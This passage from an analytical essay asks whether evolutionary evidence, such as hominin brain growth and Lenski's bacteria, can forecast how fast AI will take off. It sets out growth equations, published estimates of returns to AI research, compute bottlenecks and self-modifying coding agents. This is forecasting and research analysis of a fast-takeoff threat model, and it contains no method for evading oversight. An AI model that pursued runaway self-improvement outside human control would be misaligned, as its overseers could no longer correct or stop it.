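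Brains may also grow for reasons other than improved thinking. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* discusses a model in which large brains emerge as a by-product of selection on traits that affect fertility. Small brains can also support complex behaviour. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*, but apparently made sophisticated tools.

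Such cases count against using brain volume as a simple proxy for cognition, including in arguments for diminishing returns. If brain organization improved as well as size, cognition may have risen much faster than volume. Researchers have no direct curve of hominin cognition. They can plot stone technology and foraging range over time, as *Through Time and Across Traits* notes, but they have no accepted measure of how well hominins cooperated.

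### The floor on the value of a mutation

The third step relies less on fossils. Yudkowsky infers from the formulas for fixation that the benefits of cognitive mutations could not have become very small, because hominin brains would then have stopped improving.

The smallest advantage a mutation could have had is lower than this suggests. In a population of 10,000 with 25-year generations, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 15,000 years to spread, and one with a 0.1% advantage needs about 460,000 years. Hominin history is several times longer than that, and in a sexual species many such mutations can spread at once. A thirtyfold fall in the benefit is therefore possible, though the expected gain from each new mutation would fall nine-hundredfold. To keep improvement steady, the supply of mutations would have had to grow enormously, so Yudkowsky's reasoning does rule out steady improvement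 alongside a severe collapse in returns.

But the argument treats improvement as a series of separate mutations. Brain size depends on many genetic variants with small effects, and selection can make thousands of them slightly more or less common without fixing any. Du and colleagues' calculation describes this kind of change. It puts a limit on how fast the trait as a whole can respond, but sets no minimum on the benefit of a single variant.

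There is a larger gap between fitness and cognition. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly smarter. Suppose the first mutation improves problem-solving by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, but each gives its carrier 3% more offspring because the cleverest individual attracts the most mates. The mutations would all spread at the same pace, and the genetic record would show a series of equally successful improvements, even though problem-solving would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

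Competition has the same effect whenever the reward depends on being better than others rather than on being good at the task. A hominin that outwits its neighbours may gain food or status from a small advantage, and that reward does not have to shrink as everyone becomes smarter. Yudkowsky agrees that such inflated rewards should lower our estimate of what carries over to AI. A system working on a scientific problem gets no large reward for being only slightly better than its predecessor. We don't know how much of hominin brain growth came from this kind of competition, and we can't work it out from the formulas.

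### Rivals that died out

Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth step with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest. He argues that if cognition had become harder and harder to improve, we should likewise see several species close behind humans. For example, by the time hominins had evolved full grammar from a simple form of language, chimpanzees should have reached the simple form.

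For most of the history of *Homo*, the leading species had others close behind it. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours until they disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues find that brain volume grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. The present gap between humans and other living species is partly a result of extinction. If our ancestors helped to cause that extinction, a small advantage could have been enough, so the gap does not show that they were far ahead of the species that died out.

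These lineages are not fully independent tests, since they inherited a common ancestor's improvements. Chimpanzees are a better comparison, and their brains grew far less. That could mean that returns in the hominin line did not diminish, or that selection on chimpanzees favoured other traits.

### Recent selection in humans

Human genes continued to change after brain growth ended. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 study by John Hawks and colleagues, who argued that adaptive evolution had sped up in recent human history, perhaps a hundredfold since the start of agriculture. They attributed this to growing populations, which produced more mutations, and to farming, which exposed people to new diets and diseases. Yudkowsky notes that much of the change may concern milk, wheat and skin colour, not intelligence.

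These changes are hard to compare with earlier ones because they are so recent. Ten thousand years is only about 400 human generations. In a population of 500,000, a new mutation would need an advantage of about 6.6% to spread to everyone in that time, so most recent beneficial mutations must still be spreading. That makes them detectable, while many older ones have left fainter traces. Comparing a count of recent changes with a long-term average can therefore exaggerate a speed-up, much as short intervals do in the fossil record.

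Ancient DNA avoids part of this problem, because researchers can follow a variant through skeletons of different ages. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years, and from several thousand living people. They found strong evidence of selection at 347 places in the genome, roughly ten times as many as earlier studies had. Variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores and more schooling became more common. The team cautioned that these traits are measured in modern industrial societies, and that nobody knows what the variants did for people in the past.

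Those results show that selection has been active recently, but not that it accelerated. Showing acceleration would require an equally detailed sample from an earlier period of the same length, and DNA that old is scarce. Even if selection did accelerate a hundredfold, that would reveal little about the return curve if the cause was more people, who supply more mutations, and new environments, which strengthen selection. Both are increases in effort, and the gain per mutation could have risen or fallen at the same time.

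### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. *Changing selection pressures argument* summarizes his reasoning. For most of hominin evolution, selection did not favour scientific ability or the accumulation of culture. Once it did, humans soon became far better than chimpanzees at both. AI developers will always be trying to make systems useful, so Christiano expects no similar change in selection and therefore no sudden jump.

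Suppose, as an invented example, that each round of selection improves foraging by 1 point and, as a side effect, technological ability by 0.01 points. After 1,000 rounds, technological ability has risen by 10 points. If selection then switches to technological ability and improves it by 1 point per round, it rises by 100 points over the next 100 rounds. Technological ability now grows a hundred times faster, although selection was just as effective throughout.

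The reply weakens the second and fourth steps, because it explains both the speed of the human rise and the chimpanzees' failure to follow. It suggests that the hominin record may cover only the beginning of a curve, though it does not show that returns diminished. When selection first favors an ability, the easiest improvements are still available, so gains can come quickly even if they will later shrink. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria also rose fastest just after they entered a new environment.

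The reply makes sudden jumps in AI unlikely only if developers don't overlook simple changes that would greatly improve their systems. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that such changes must exist for chimps, since humans evolved. If AI developers optimize for something that only loosely tracks general ability, they could miss large improvements, much as selection on chimpanzees did, but if they optimize directly for general usefulness, they should find them earlier and in smaller steps.

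In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examines the weaknesses of Christiano's reply. He calls the arguments speculative, and writing the essay moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. He notes that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

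## Evolutionary curves in a model of AI takeoff, beside measured returns in AI research

The evolutionary records give values of the returns parameter *r*, which a forecaster can put into the growth equation that economists use to model AI takeoff and compare with the values measured for AI research.

### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, for example the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and let *E* be research effort. The equation is

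d*A*/d*t* = *cEA*^(1 − *b*),

where *c* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *b* = 0, a unit of effort always raises *A* by the same percentage. If *b* = 1, it always adds the same amount, and if *b* is larger still, it adds less and less.

When effort is constant, the solution is

*A* = (*A*₀^*b* + *bcEt*)^(1/*b*),

where *A*₀ is the starting level. In the long run *A* grows in proportion to *t*^(1/*b*), so *r*, the number of doublings of *A* for each doubling of total effort, is 1/*b*.

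Feedback enters through *E*. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Effort then grows in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *CA*^(2 − *b*),

where *C* is another constant. If *r* is below 1, *A* grows in the long run as *t*^(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate itself rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, because something the equation leaves out would stop the process first.

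In this model, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2 that factor is 0.71, so if the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones fit into the next two and a half years. At *r* = 0.8 the factor is 1.19, and the percentage growth rate of *A* falls over time. But *A* still grows as *t*⁴, which curves steeply upward on a graph with linear axes.

Fuller models replace *E* with *E*^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The threshold is still 1, but *r* becomes λ/*b*. A curve measured under constant effort gives only 1/*b*, which is an upper limit on *r*.

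### The bacterial curve on both sides of the threshold

Lenski's bacteria evolved under nearly constant effort, so the exponents of their fitness curves can be used directly in the equation. The table ignores the penalty for parallel work and shows what would happen if effort grew in step with each measure of progress.

| Measure used as *A* | *r* | Growth if effort rises with *A* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
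|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness, *w* | 0.095 | *t*^0.105 | 740 times |
| Improvement over the ancestor, *s* | 0.30 | *t*^0.43 | 5 times |
| Ratio after a three-day contest | about 2 | Infinite in finite time | 0.7 times |

If the first doubling took a month, the second would take 61 years on the first measure, five months on the second and three weeks on the third. A forecaster could therefore use the same bacteria to predict near-stagnation or an explosion, depending on how they express the bacteria's progress.

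The third value is approximate because the ratio does not follow an exact power law. Its exponent rises from about 1.9 at generation 10,000 to 2.3 at generation 60,000. The exponent also grows with the length of the contest. Between generations 20,000 and 40,000, it exceeds 1 when the contest lasts longer than about 1.4 days.

The penalty for parallel work would change the result again. In the populations that became mutators, a hundredfold increase in mutations made the search about twice as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.15. If extra effort meant more mutations in the same flask, the *r* of 2 would fall to 0.3, well below the threshold. The penalty would not apply if the effort went into more generations per day.

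### What *A* has to measure

The threshold at *r* = 1 applies only if doubling *A* doubles research effort, so *A* has to be the quantity that speeds up research. Suppose instead that effort rises as *A*^*m*. The growth rate then rises only if

*mr* > 1.

For relative fitness, *m* would have to exceed 10.5, so doubling *w* would have to make the search nearly 1,500 times faster. The required speedup would be ten times for *s* and only 1.4 times for the three-day ratio.

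These requirements differ because doubling the three-day ratio is a much smaller biological change than doubling *w*. Changing the scale multiplies *r* and divides *m* by the same factor, so their product doesn't depend on the scale as long as feedback and progress are measured on the same one.

Greater fitness did not speed up the search in the flasks, because the daily dilution fixes the number of generations and the evolved populations contain fewer cells than the ancestor's did. With almost no feedback (*m* is about zero or slightly negative), the bacteria would not take off on any scale, including the one that gives an *r* of 2.

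If hominin cognition rose linearly under constant selection, as Yudkowsky suggests, *r* would be 1. With feedback, growth would then be exponential if research speed rose in proportion to cognition, and faster than exponential only if research speed rose more than proportionally. Hominin skulls also provide no evidence about which relationship holds, because hominins did not redesign their own brains.

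The value of *r* itself also depends on how strong selection was. For *A* to grow at a steady percentage rate, effort has to grow *b* times as fast as *A*, which gives

*r* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of effort.

In Gingerich's long-term trend, brain volume doubles every 1.7 million years. If the strength of selection also doubled every million years, *r* was 1/1.7, or 0.59. If selection was constant, no finite *r* fits, because steady percentage growth without any increase in selection means *b* = 0. Since the strength of selection is unknown, brain volume could be on either side of the threshold too.

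### Estimates of *r* for software

In AI research, there are records of both the level of software and the effort behind it, though they are often poor. The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts the estimated Elo gain from each update into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. This avoids the ambiguity of chess ratings, since twice as many copies of a program can run if each needs half the computing time. The paper measures effort by the number of tests of proposed changes and estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

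Epoch AI also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. All four median estimates were above 1, but not significantly. Each was based on a single average growth rate, so Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight. Returns in software seem high compared with the wider US economy, where similar methods give an *r* of 0.25 to 0.32.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts more weight on language models. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, compared with about every 16 months for image recognition. Eth and Davidson used six months for language models, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after the initial training. They concluded that software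 efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which implies an *r* above 1. A later Forethought study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision to estimate *r* at 1.2.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers and also found central estimates of *r* above 1. When they measured it by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, they got an *r* of about 0.96. They assumed that efficiency tripled each year (growth of about 1.1 in natural-log units) and that effort grew slightly faster.

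Two newer estimates are also close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli divides annual growth in efficiency (0.92 in natural-log units) by growth in staff at leading AI companies (0.86), which gives 1.07. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, takes both efficiency and research inputs to be tripling each year, which gives 1.

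| Estimate | Type of software | Measure of effort | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess engine | Tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI | Researchers | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Research inputs | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
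| Tadepalli | Language models | Company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and chips | 1 | None given |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. The estimates are also not independent, because several rely on the same few measurements of efficiency.

Errors in measuring effort could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, an idea from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. A count of one company's staff misses academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth rate of effort and raise *r*.

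As with bacteria, the result depends on how progress is measured. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency in the initial training of language models improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research inputs tripled each year, those rates would give *r* values of 0.83 and 0.37.

### From better software to more research

In these estimates, AI systems do all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. More labour may not be enough, since even unlimited copies of a weak model such as GPT-2 would contribute little to AI research.

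Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the work done per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, with a separate version of *r* above 1 for each.

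Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the task length, in human working time, at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Combining these figures with the distribution of task lengths gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22.

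Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of simulations, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI speeds up research now, before full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the feedback loop between AI capability and research to sustain its own acceleration, each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%, so that a 4.5-point gain doubled it.

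The best available figures suggest that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Models gained 16 points after February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain. At this rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. In the terms used earlier, *m* is about 0.56 and *r* is 1, so their product is well below the threshold.

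Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest points may have been worth more. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

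AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, which takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a huge increase in AI labour might produce many more ideas than anyone can test.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In a standard economic model, doubling labour alone then multiplies effective effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, instead of doubling it. This cuts *r* by a factor of three. Their central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

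Other formulas impose a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses one in which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the formula is

speed-up = (0.5*L*^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5),

where *L* is the factor by which labour increases. A hundred times as much labour makes research 6 times faster, and a million times as much makes it 24 times faster. As *L* grows without limit, the first term disappears and the speed-up approaches 2⁵ = 32.

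Such a ceiling rules out growth to infinity but not a fast takeoff. At 30 times the current pace, a year's worth of software progress would take 12 days, at least until improvements became harder to find.

The evidence on how well labour can replace computing power is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and above 1 when one can readily replace the other. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity fell to about 0, which would make computing power a hard limit. Their data on wages and research computing were sparse, and the result depends almost entirely on which model is right.

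Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas. This helps less if the important experiments have to be as large as the latest models. Gundlach and colleagues' finding about scale adds to that concern, because some improvements may help only as computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues, however, suggest that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for different improvements.

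### AI that chooses experiments

If chips are scarce, researchers can get more out of them by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

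The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who used the same coding agent and had the same limits. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it reaches a given score with half the computing time the expert needed.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

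Final scores rose much more slowly than the multiplier. The models' gains over a simple baseline, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. On recent trends, the multiplier grows eightfold in nine months, while these relative gains grow by a factor of only 1.5. Diminishing returns within each task could explain the difference. If the gain in score rises with the fifth root of computing time, using each hour eight times as efficiently multiplies the final gain by 8^0.2, or about 1.5. Lenski's mutators also gained much more in speed than in fitness.

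The multiplier is closer to the quantity in the growth equation, because it measures how much faster research goes with the same chips. But it compares runs at scores that both the model and the expert reached, so it does not show how far the model could surpass the expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model. The multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds a second way for better AI to speed up research. If AI directed all research and no money went to human researchers, the loop would sustain its own acceleration for most plausible values of the benefit from smarter AI researchers.

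The conclusion is much weaker if humans still do part of the work. If a third of spending goes to human researchers, the loop does not sustain itself when experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Older estimates put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing models, and experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. With that division of spending, the loop would probably not sustain itself.

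The tasks were also easier to score than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. They also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most adjusted or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. If easy adjustments run out, the three-month doubling may not last, just as Lenski's bacteria could not keep up their early pace.

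### An evolutionary search run by AI agents

AI developers have also built searches that copy evolution directly. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus a program that controls how the model uses tools, edits files and checks its work. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and has it rewrite its own program. It then tests the new version on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

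Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, an average of about 0.4 percentage points per iteration. The odds of success rose fourfold, from one success for every four failures to one for every failure. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These starting and final scores do not determine *r*, and a percentage score has to flatten eventually because it cannot exceed 100.

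Unlike Lenski's bacteria, these agents are selected for the same ability they use to produce their descendants. An agent that is better at coding should also be better at rewriting its own code. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and that version improved less. This is direct evidence of feedback, though only in part of the system, because the underlying language model never changed. The search could find better ways to use the model's abilities but could not retrain it.

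## Arguments for and against inferring AI takeoff speed from evolution

Writers on AI cite evolution to support three kinds of claim. Some treat the human brain as proof that a physical system can have human-level intelligence. Others use evolution to put an upper limit on how hard such a system is to build, because engineers should do at least as well as blind selection. A third group uses evolution to forecast the course of AI progress, such as whether it will speed up or slow down once AI reaches human level. Claims about takeoff speed are of this third kind, which needs the most support.

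### Proof of possibility

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) recounts Moravec's comparison of machine intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Likewise, an unguided physical process produced human intelligence, so no law of nature forbids it. One success is enough to prove this, even if it depended on luck.

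Evolution shows that human-level intelligence is possible. The philosopher David Chalmers drew a slightly stronger conclusion, that people can probably build human-level AI "before long", but that requires a further claim about how difficult the problem is. Takeoff, however, begins at human level. Evolution has not produced anything far more intelligent than humans, so it can't show that such a system is possible, let alone how soon one would follow the first human-level AI.

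### Engineers compared with natural selection

Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find improvements easier to make than selection did. For example, selection has produced very few freely rotating wheels, including one in ATP synthase, an enzyme that helps cells store energy. Selection cannot plan ahead, and a half-formed wheel is rarely useful, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky also imagines car makers working under the same limits as selection, where each 2% improvement to an engine has only a 4% chance of spreading and takes a thousand generations to do so.

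Much of natural selection also acted on traits other than intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as energy use and slower maturation. Much of it was driven by contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal.

They also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the process by brute force. By their count, roughly 10^25 neurons are alive at any time. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (The lower end seems to be nearer 10^34 when calculated from their inputs.) The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second.

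Engineers could avoid many of natural selection's inefficiencies, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computing power. Subtracting those savings leaves a requirement anywhere from 10^6 operations per second, which any phone exceeds, to 10^39, which is far beyond any existing computer. This range is too wide to rule out much, and even a narrow one would only help estimate the effort needed to reach human level, not the speed of progress afterwards.

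### A lower curve with a different shape

The next table uses invented numbers for the effort needed to make four successive improvements to a mind. Both teams of engineers need less effort than natural selection at every step.

| Improvement | Natural selection | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Second | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 10 | 900 |

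Team A's returns are linear, like selection's, while Team B's diminish sharply. A forecaster who knows only that engineers outperform selection can't tell whether the engineers' returns are more like Team A's or Team B's.

Yudkowsky grants that AI progress may follow a different curve from evolution. Still, he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Engineers would be far faster than natural selection at both stages, but selection covered the second stage much faster than the first.

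Animal brains first appeared about 600 million years ago, and *Homo erectus* about 1.8 million years ago. If AI development had the same proportions, engineers who took 80 years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* would need about three more months to reach the human level. If evolution's time is used only as an upper bound, that last step could take up to 1.8 million years, so the three-month forecast depends almost entirely on assuming that the proportions match.

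Yudkowsky defends that assumption by arguing that humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have nearly everything needed to build ours. The second stage would be slow only if some obstacle were hard for engineers to overcome but easy for natural selection, and he considers any specific obstacle of that kind improbable unless there is evidence for it.

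This reasoning applies better to an AI that copies the brain than to the AI people have built. Language came late in human evolution, but AI systems became fluent before robots had an ape's dexterity. Yudkowsky says that if the second stage turned out to be slow, he would infer that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like it, much as chess programs beat people at chess without sharing their other abilities. Engineers who don't copy the brain may meet the difficulties in a different order, so the timing of advances in evolution is a poor guide to the timing of advances in AI.

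### Luck and observer selection

Evolution's success on Earth may also make intelligence look easier to produce than it is. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a world where a smooth path leads from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, so that most planets with life produce it, with one where only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves would find that it evolved on their own planet, because they could not otherwise exist to ask.

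How much this matters depends on what observers can infer from their own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose a universe has a million life-bearing planets, and intelligence evolves on all of them under one theory but on only one under another. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist. Both theories then predict that observers will find intelligence in their own past, so finding it favours neither. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn from all possible observers, which favours the theory with more observers, here by a million to one.

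Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to the self-indication assumption because it supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under common alternatives to the assumption, they find that the evidence is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it rules out many specific ways this could be true.

Yudkowsky replies that the hominin period is too short to include a very improbable step. He imagines lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than five hours on average. The few who open all five will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. When the average wait far exceeds the time available, a lock is about equally likely to open at any moment, so the successes are spread across the five hours.

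A rough version of this test works for Earth. Suppose the path to intelligence included five very improbable steps in four billion years of life. The chance that a given step took less than *x* years is

1 − (1 − *x* / 4,000,000,000)^5.

That is 0.5% for the roughly 4 million years since *Australopithecus* appeared, and about 6% for the 50 million years that Yudkowsky puts between mouse-like ancestors and humans. A very improbable step is more likely to have come earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, where engineers may face no comparable difficulty.

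Ordinary luck is still possible, since a change that takes 20 million years on average would occur within 2 million years about one time in ten. The reply also covers only progress up to human intelligence. Progress beyond that could be much harder, and the hominin record would not show this.

### When the process changes

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how to forecast the shape of the curve. Hanson favours the outside view, which predicts an event from the record of similar events rather than from its particular details. For example, people can usually predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better from last year's date than from this year's plans. He argues that errors accumulate quickly when people reason about details, and that new concepts should prove useful where data are plentiful before anyone applies them to distant events. He therefore extrapolates his sequence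 of growth modes from measured series.

Yudkowsky answers with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists had observed that lower unemployment tended to come with higher inflation, a relationship they call the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model the causes of such a pattern, because the pattern may depend on the old policy.

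Yudkowsky considers computer chips a more relevant example. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, doubled computing speed about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on the computers they were improving, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the total time would never exceed 36 months. He expects that such engineers would make faster progress than the old trend, though he doesn't treat the calculation as a serious numerical forecast.

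The Lucas critique shows that a curve may stop holding when the process behind it changes, but some curves could still hold. Part of the bacterial curve apparently did, since Wiser and colleagues could explain the higher fitness of Lenski's mutators with a higher mutation rate and the same strength of diminishing returns. Lucas wanted economists to look for underlying parameters of this kind. Nobody knows whether AI research has one that is equally stable.

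The critique also applies to Yudkowsky's own argument from hominins, which uses returns under natural selection as a guide to returns in a self-improving AI. He can reply that engineers and AIs should find improvements more easily than selection did, but even then, the difficulty of finding further improvements may change at a different rate than it did under selection.

Another weakness of the outside view is that forecasters choose different comparisons. Hanson compares the arrival of machine intelligence with that of farming and industry, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the growth of computing power. A commenter on an internet forum chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky argues that the growth curves in history describe different processes, so we can't learn the shape of the next one by counting how many accelerated. He prefers a causal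 model, but concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

### Feedback that levelled off

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman argues that feedback need not produce runaway growth, because a loop can return less than people put into it. Teachers train other teachers, and better chips run chip-design software faster, but neither teaching nor chip design has exploded. Biological feedback has not produced runaway growth either. For example, a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing might pay $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. It would save $300,000 a year and need almost 17 years to recover the cost.

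This explains why many loops die out, but it doesn't show that all of them must. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear pile contains a counterexample. Each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out further, the neutron level rose and then settled. With a steady source of neutrons and a multiplication factor *k* below 1, the level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source alone would provide, which is 10 times for *k* = 0.9 and 100 times for *k* = 0.99.

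The team then pulled the rod out another twelve inches, *k* passed 1, and the neutron level rose about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before they shut the pile down. Someone who had seen only the earlier stages might have concluded that the level always stops rising.

Feedback in biological evolution is weak and resembles the stages that levelled off, so the fact that evolution did not accelerate out of control is poor evidence about what a much stronger feedback loop would do.

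Newman is probably right that every loop eventually meets a limit, but a limit prevents a fast takeoff only if it is close enough. The maximum mass of land mammals increased more than a thousandfold before levelling off, and an AI could likewise improve enormously before it stalled.

Newman also points out that Earth still exists in its present form, so no recursive process in its history has spiralled completely out of control. Observer selection weakens this evidence, because nobody would be here to record a process that had destroyed the planet. Newman accepts that AI could be the first exception and suggests tracking measures such as how fast AI improves relative to research spending, how much of the research AI does, and how much leading models depend on data written by humans. These measures are more informative than past recursive processes because they concern AI itself.

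### Whether culture explains the human jump

Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become far more general, and cite early humans as a precedent. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human abilities jumped because humans began to pass on much more of what they learned during their lives, and that this cause does not apply to AI. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die.

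Pope estimated that culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if it preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or more than a billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once.

Pope argues that AI developers have no such untapped reserve. Their models already learn from knowledge that earlier generations wrote down, and developers use most of their computing power to train large models rather than to search through millions of small variations in design. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a jump like the human one, though he thinks AI could still take off quickly by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data.

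Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, objects that progress requires selecting good ideas and continuing to build on them, as well as generating and transmitting ideas. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense.

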